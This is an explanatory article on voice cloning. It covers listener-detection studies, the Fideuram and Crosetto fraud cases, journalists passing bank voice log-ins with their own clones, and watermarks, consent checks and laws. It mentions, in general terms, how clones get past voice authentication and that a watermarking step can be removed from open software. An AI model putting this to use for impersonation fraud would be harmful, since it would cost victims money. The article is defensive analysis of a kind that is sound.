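Joint systems struggle with unfamiliar recordings, as detectors alone do. The WildSpoof Challenge tests joint systems on speech collected outside the laboratory. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026) describes one entry that did notably worse on the final evaluation set than on the earlier one. Its developers suggest that the final recordings were harder or came from unfamiliar conditions.

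## Listeners, fraud calls and voice log-ins

Spoof detectors and speaker verifiers protect only the services that run them. On an ordinary phone call, the listener is the only check on a cloned voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) note in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that detecting a fake during a call is still a hard technical problem. A listener can mistake the clone for the person it imitates, or mistake synthetic speech for human speech. Researchers test these two errors separately, and the results differ.

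### The ASVspoof 2019 listening test

For the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, Wang and colleagues asked 1,145 people to imagine working in a bank's call centre. In one task they rated from 1 to 10 how sure they were that a human had produced a clip. In the other they rated how sure they were that the speaker in a clip was the same as in an earlier recording of the customer. The instructions warned that turning away too many real customers would bring complaints. Each of the 13 attacks in the main test set received about 1,200 scores.

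The most convincing attack was A10, Google's cloning system with a WaveRNN vocoder. Listeners' ratings of its similarity to the customer did not differ significantly from their ratings of the customer's real recordings (p = 0.81), and their ratings of how human it sounded differed only marginally (p = 0.012). A11, the same system with Griffin-Lim in place of WaveRNN, was much easier for listeners to catch, although the two were almost equally hard for the speaker verifier to reject. A13, a voice converter, also did well against the verifier, but listeners easily recognised it as fake.

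Listeners in the similarity task were instructed to count any artificial voice as a different speaker. A low similarity score for A11 could therefore mean that the voice did not resemble the target speaker or only that it sounded synthetic.

### Judging who is speaking

Barrington and her colleagues tested whether listeners could match a speaker separately from whether they could spot an artificial voice. They used ElevenLabs' instant cloning service to clone the voices of 220 American volunteers from their answers to two short prompts. Then they played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked only whether the speaker was the same, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial.

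| Pair of clips | Median listener's share of "same" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The clones were convincing but not perfect. About 59% of listeners answered "same" for every real pair, and 27% did so for every pair with a clone.

In Tang and Groh's VIPBench, listeners answered "same" less often than in the ElevenLabs study, for both clones (59%) and real pairs (69%). Much of the difference comes from the recordings, which Tang and Groh took from different interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice varies more than it does in answers to a single set of prompts. When they played two segments of one recording, the share of "same" answers rose to 91%. The two studies agree fairly well when clones are compared with real pairs. On a scale from the result for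 different people to the result for the same person, clones were 81% of the way up in the ElevenLabs study and three quarters of the way up in VIPBench.

Clones also vary widely in how well they fool listeners, which an average doesn't show. In VIPBench, most listeners answered "different" for 26% of the 400 clone pairs, and the vote tied for another 16%. An attacker who can listen to several clones and keep the best one may fool people more often than the average clone does.

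Neither study closely matches a fraud call, in which the imitated voice usually belongs to someone the victim knows. Listeners in VIPBench failed to name the first speaker in 78% of trials, even though all the speakers were public figures. People match familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a clone may be less likely to fool a relative or colleague. But the victim has no second recording to compare the voice with.

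### Judging whether speech is real

Barrington and her colleagues played single clips to another 300 people and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments with 50 British listeners each. The experiments compared 40 real voices with ElevenLabs clones of the same people, each made from about four minutes of speech, and with generic ElevenLabs voices that don't imitate a specific person. In Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged 35,532 clips in an online game. The fake clips came from 138 systems.

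Percentages alone are misleading here, since a listener who calls everything human gets every real clip right. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to prefer one answer:

d′ = z(share of real clips called real) − z(share of fakes called real)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means listeners cannot tell real voices from synthetic ones. In Lavan and her colleagues' first experiment with clones, listeners called 62% of real voices and 58% of clones human. Since z(0.62) is 0.305 and z(0.58) is 0.202, d′ is 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.10.

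| Study and type of fake | Real clips called real | Fakes called real | d′ from these shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 58% | 0.1 |
| The same, clones and generic voices together: clones | 72% | 70% | 0.1 |
| The same, generic voices alone | 81% | 41% | 1.1 |
| Müller and Choong, 138 systems | 64% | 29% | 0.9 |

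The clones in the second and third rows were almost impossible to tell from real voices, although they came from the same provider as those in the first row. One reason may be that Lavan and her colleagues removed breaths, background noise and silences from every recording, real and fake, and discarded clips with obvious faults. A fraudster can also discard bad clips, but real callers breathe, and removing the breaths may have made the real voices less convincing.

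Listeners' accuracy in the online game also varied with the type of system. They caught 61% of fakes from commercial services, 66% of those from systems that generate codec tokens as a language model does, and 75% of those from older designs such as Tacotron 2. A detector built on wav2vec 2.0 was right 94.5% of the time overall, but its training included public and internal data that may resemble the test clips.

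### Whether listeners now distrust real speech

Müller and Choong compared their results with a 2021 version of the same game. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have grown suspicious of genuine speech, rather than worse at hearing the flaws of synthesis.

Listeners became more suspicious, but they also became worse at telling real clips from fakes, presumably because the fakes had improved. Greater suspicion alone would have led them to call more clips of both kinds fake, and so to catch more fakes. The 2021 shares give a d′ of 1.2 (d′ measures how well listeners tell the two apart). At that d′, listeners suspicious enough to accept only 64% of real clips would catch about 80% of fakes. They actually caught 71%, and d′ had fallen to 0.9.

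The recordings also changed. The 2021 game used the studio-quality ASVspoof 2019 dataset, while some of the real clips in 2026 were home recordings or internet audio, some of which may have sounded fake for reasons unrelated to trust.

Lavan and her colleagues found that suspicion can also rise within a single experiment. Listeners called 81% of the real voices human when the other clips were generic AI voices, but 62% of the same voices when the other clips were clones. People seem to judge real speech partly by the fakes they hear beside it. If so, Müller and Choong's game may show how people react to better fakes in a test, and is weaker evidence of how they treat an ordinary call.

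### Training and scam scripts

Practice helps listeners a little. Players in the online game, who learned the right answer after every clip, were correct 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. They stopped improving after about 20 rounds. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand made only a slight difference.

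Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of speech labelled as human or cloned. The listeners barely improved at telling the two apart, but after the training their brain activity differed between human and cloned speech from about 55 milliseconds into the signal. The researchers hope that longer or better-directed training could teach people to use this difference.

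Most of these tests use neutral sentences. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, with the same "uh"s and "um"s written into the human and AI versions. Its 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The study is too small to give a reliable rate, and its human clips came from only two people reading a script, who may have sounded artificial. The AI voices were also generic, so the result doesn't apply to recognising a particular person.

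### The Fideuram fraud

The largest recent case was at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Fraudsters took €95 million, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller who appeared to be a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the request. The chairman told the finance department to make a series of transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

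The sources told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026), citing the newspaper Corriere della Sera, adds that the chairman knew the lawyer and found the voice credible. The real lawyer was not involved.

Neither account names the software, explains how the fraudsters obtained recordings of the lawyer, or cites a forensic analysis of the call. The fraudsters may have used live voice conversion, text-to-speech or prepared clips, or a person may have mimicked the lawyer's voice. Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment. The request itself arrived as a written message, so the voice was only one part of the deception.

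Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly and alerted banks and authorities abroad. Sky TG24 reports that China blocked more than €40 million and that a court order in May froze €13 million in Portugal, which fits Reuters' figure of roughly €53 million recovered. Reuters puts the missing money at about €36 million, which the fraudsters converted into cryptocurrency, so the published figures leave some €6 million unaccounted for. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the loss as €39.5 million and reports that Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank were also victims of AI scams. Milan prosecutors are investigating one foreign national, whose name may be false. The chairman, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation.

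### The false defence minister and the Biden robocall

A year earlier, callers imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked wealthy business figures to help pay ransoms for fictitious journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. According to StratNews Global, the targets included Giorgio Armani and Prada's Patrizio Bertelli, but officials believed only Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, had paid. L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* reports that he made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, and that the authorities recovered the money. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reports that prosecutors were investigating two foreign citizens.

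Several people received the call, and one is known to have paid. News reports over-represent successful attempts. A fraudster who makes enough calls can profit even if most people hang up.

In the best-documented case, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in January 2024 in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The technique is known because the people involved were identified. Barrington and her colleagues report that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, was behind the call, and that the man who made the audio earned $150 and used ElevenLabs, whose instant cloning cost as little as $5 a month.

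### What the FBI's totals measure

The 2024 annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists 859,532 complaints of online crime and $16.6 billion in losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounts for 21,442 of those complaints and about $2.8 billion of the losses.

These totals do not show how much money criminals stole with voice cloning. The centre sorts complaints by type of fraud, so a false order from a chief executive falls under the same heading whether it came by email, from a mimic or from a clone. Victims often cannot tell which it was, since listeners do poorly in tests. Some victims do not complain because they are embarrassed or never discover the fraud. A rise in the total could therefore come from more fraud, larger thefts or more reporting, and is not by itself evidence of more cloning.

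### Journalists' tests of voice log-ins

Some banks and public agencies let customers identify themselves by voice, and several reporters have tested this on their own accounts with clones of their own voices. In February 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice got into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain with a clone made with ElevenLabs. Some of his attempts failed, and he also had to give his date of birth. Once logged in, he could hear his balance and recent transactions. Lloyds said that voice identification was optional and safer than questions about personal details, and that it had not seen fraudsters use synthetic voices against its customers.

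The next month, Guardian Australia reported that a journalist had used a clone made from four minutes of his speech, along with his customer number, to get into his own record at Centrelink, the Australian welfare service. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, called voice identification highly secure and said it continually scanned for threats. In April, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal used a clone of her voice to get past the voice check on Chase's credit card line. Chase pointed out that customers have to give further information before they can move money. In 2024, a BBC reporter's clone passed the voice checks at Santander and Halifax.

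These tests show that the clones could work, but not how often. Each reporter tried one voice, knew the other details the system asked for, and had an incentive to keep trying until something worked. The banks may also have changed their systems since. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo (2023) measured success rates against the voice authentication in Amazon Connect, Amazon's call centre product, using fakes altered to mislead it. The fakes succeeded in 10% of single four-second attempts and in over 40% of attacks lasting less than 30 seconds.

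The institutions' replies are partly persuasive, because a stolen date of birth is no better protection than a voice. But voice spoofing helps a fraudster a great deal if they already have the personal details and the voice check is the only other barrier.

### Call-backs and second factors

The simplest defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and call the person back on a number already on file. In the Fideuram case the fraudsters made the confirming call themselves, and a call to the real lawyer's office would probably have exposed the fraud. Checking the number on the screen is not enough, because callers can fake it.

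Fraudsters prevent call-backs by insisting on urgency or secrecy, and listeners who trust their ears will see no need to make one. Companies can require a call-back and a second person's approval for every payment above a set amount, including those the chairman orders, so that the checks don't depend on an employee becoming suspicious. This also delays every genuine payment above that amount.

Voice log-ins are safer with a second factor that a recording of the customer's voice does not reveal, such as a cryptographic key stored on a registered phone. One-time codes sent by text message are weaker because a caller can persuade a customer to read one aloud.

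### Consent checks by cloning services

A cloning service can ask for proof that the speaker consents to being cloned. In a strong version, the speaker must read a randomly chosen sentence aloud within a short time. The service transcribes the reading to check the words, then uses speaker verification to check that the voice matches the uploaded recordings. An old recording of the target will almost never contain that sentence.

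Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning services in 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of checking consent for the cloning it tried. Users only had to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. Speakers need not be involved at all. Lavan and her colleagues, for example, made their 40 clones from an existing speech collection, without the speakers taking part.

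Even a strict consent check relies on speaker verification, which clones can fool, so it also needs a good spoof detector. Such checks apply only to companies that run cloning as a service. Anyone can run open systems such as F5-TTS or CosyVoice on their own computer without being asked for consent.

### How an audio watermark works

A watermark is a faint signal that a speech generator adds to its output so that software can recognise the output later. In the simplest kind, the provider keeps a secret sequence *w* of random +1s and −1s, one for each audio sample, and adds a very quiet copy of it to the speech *x*:

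y = x + αw

To read the mark, the provider multiplies each sample of a recording by the matching value of *w* and averages the products. The mark contributes α to each product, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. The speech contributes positive and negative values at random, which nearly cancel. Over N samples, the leftover is typically about σ/√N, where σ is the speech's average strength.

Suppose the speech has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 and the mark has an amplitude α of 0.001, which makes the mark 40 decibels quieter than the speech. Ten seconds at 24,000 samples a second gives N = 240,000, so the leftover speech is about 0.0002 and the mark is 4.9 times as large. A threshold of 3.5 would wrongly flag about one unmarked clip in 4,300 and miss about 8% of marked ones. With one second of audio, the mark is only 1.5 times as large as the leftover speech, which is too little to detect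 it reliably.

Newer systems replace the fixed sequence with neural networks. In AudioSeal, which Meta researchers published in 2024, one network generates a mark to suit the speech, and another estimates whether each audio sample is marked. During training, noise, filtering and compression degrade the marked audio before it reaches the second network, so the first learns to make marks that survive. The mark can also carry a 16-bit message, enough to distinguish 65,536 versions of a model.

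The watermark still has to reach the person who needs it. A phone line passes only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, which carry about a third of the energy of the random sequence in the example. Neural codecs and vocoders are a greater problem because their compact input leaves out inaudible details such as the watermark, unless it was trained to survive them.

The larger limit of watermarking is that it depends on the speech generator adding the mark. Bhatti and colleagues note that watermarking methods typically assume that the whole system adopts them, but a fraudster can choose a generator without a watermark or, with open software, remove the step that adds it. Finding a mark is therefore good evidence that speech is synthetic, but the absence of a mark is only weak evidence that it is real. A bank can check for marks automatically, but somebody answering a phone at home usually has no way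 to detect one.

### Labelling and robocall rules

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices, so such calls generally need the recipient's prior consent. The commission fined Kramer $6 million over the Biden calls, mainly for faking the number they came from, and the phone company Lingo Telecom paid $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in 2025. Rules on labelling AI-generated audio come mostly from the states. California's AI Transparency Act, scheduled to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in the audio they generate.

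The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the result is artificial. Both duties were originally due to start in August 2026. An older EU directive on electronic privacy requires companies to get consent before they use automated calling machines for marketing.

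India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Services that let people make synthetic audio must begin it with a clear spoken notice and, where feasible, embed permanent information about its origin. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. These rules mainly cover what people publish online. Private phone calls fall under separate rules that require commercial callers to register.

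All these laws bind companies that can be found and fined. They make it riskier for a legitimate service to produce unmarked clones and for a phone company to carry illegal calls in bulk. They have much less effect on someone who runs open software abroad and makes a single call to a chairman, since that person is already committing fraud.
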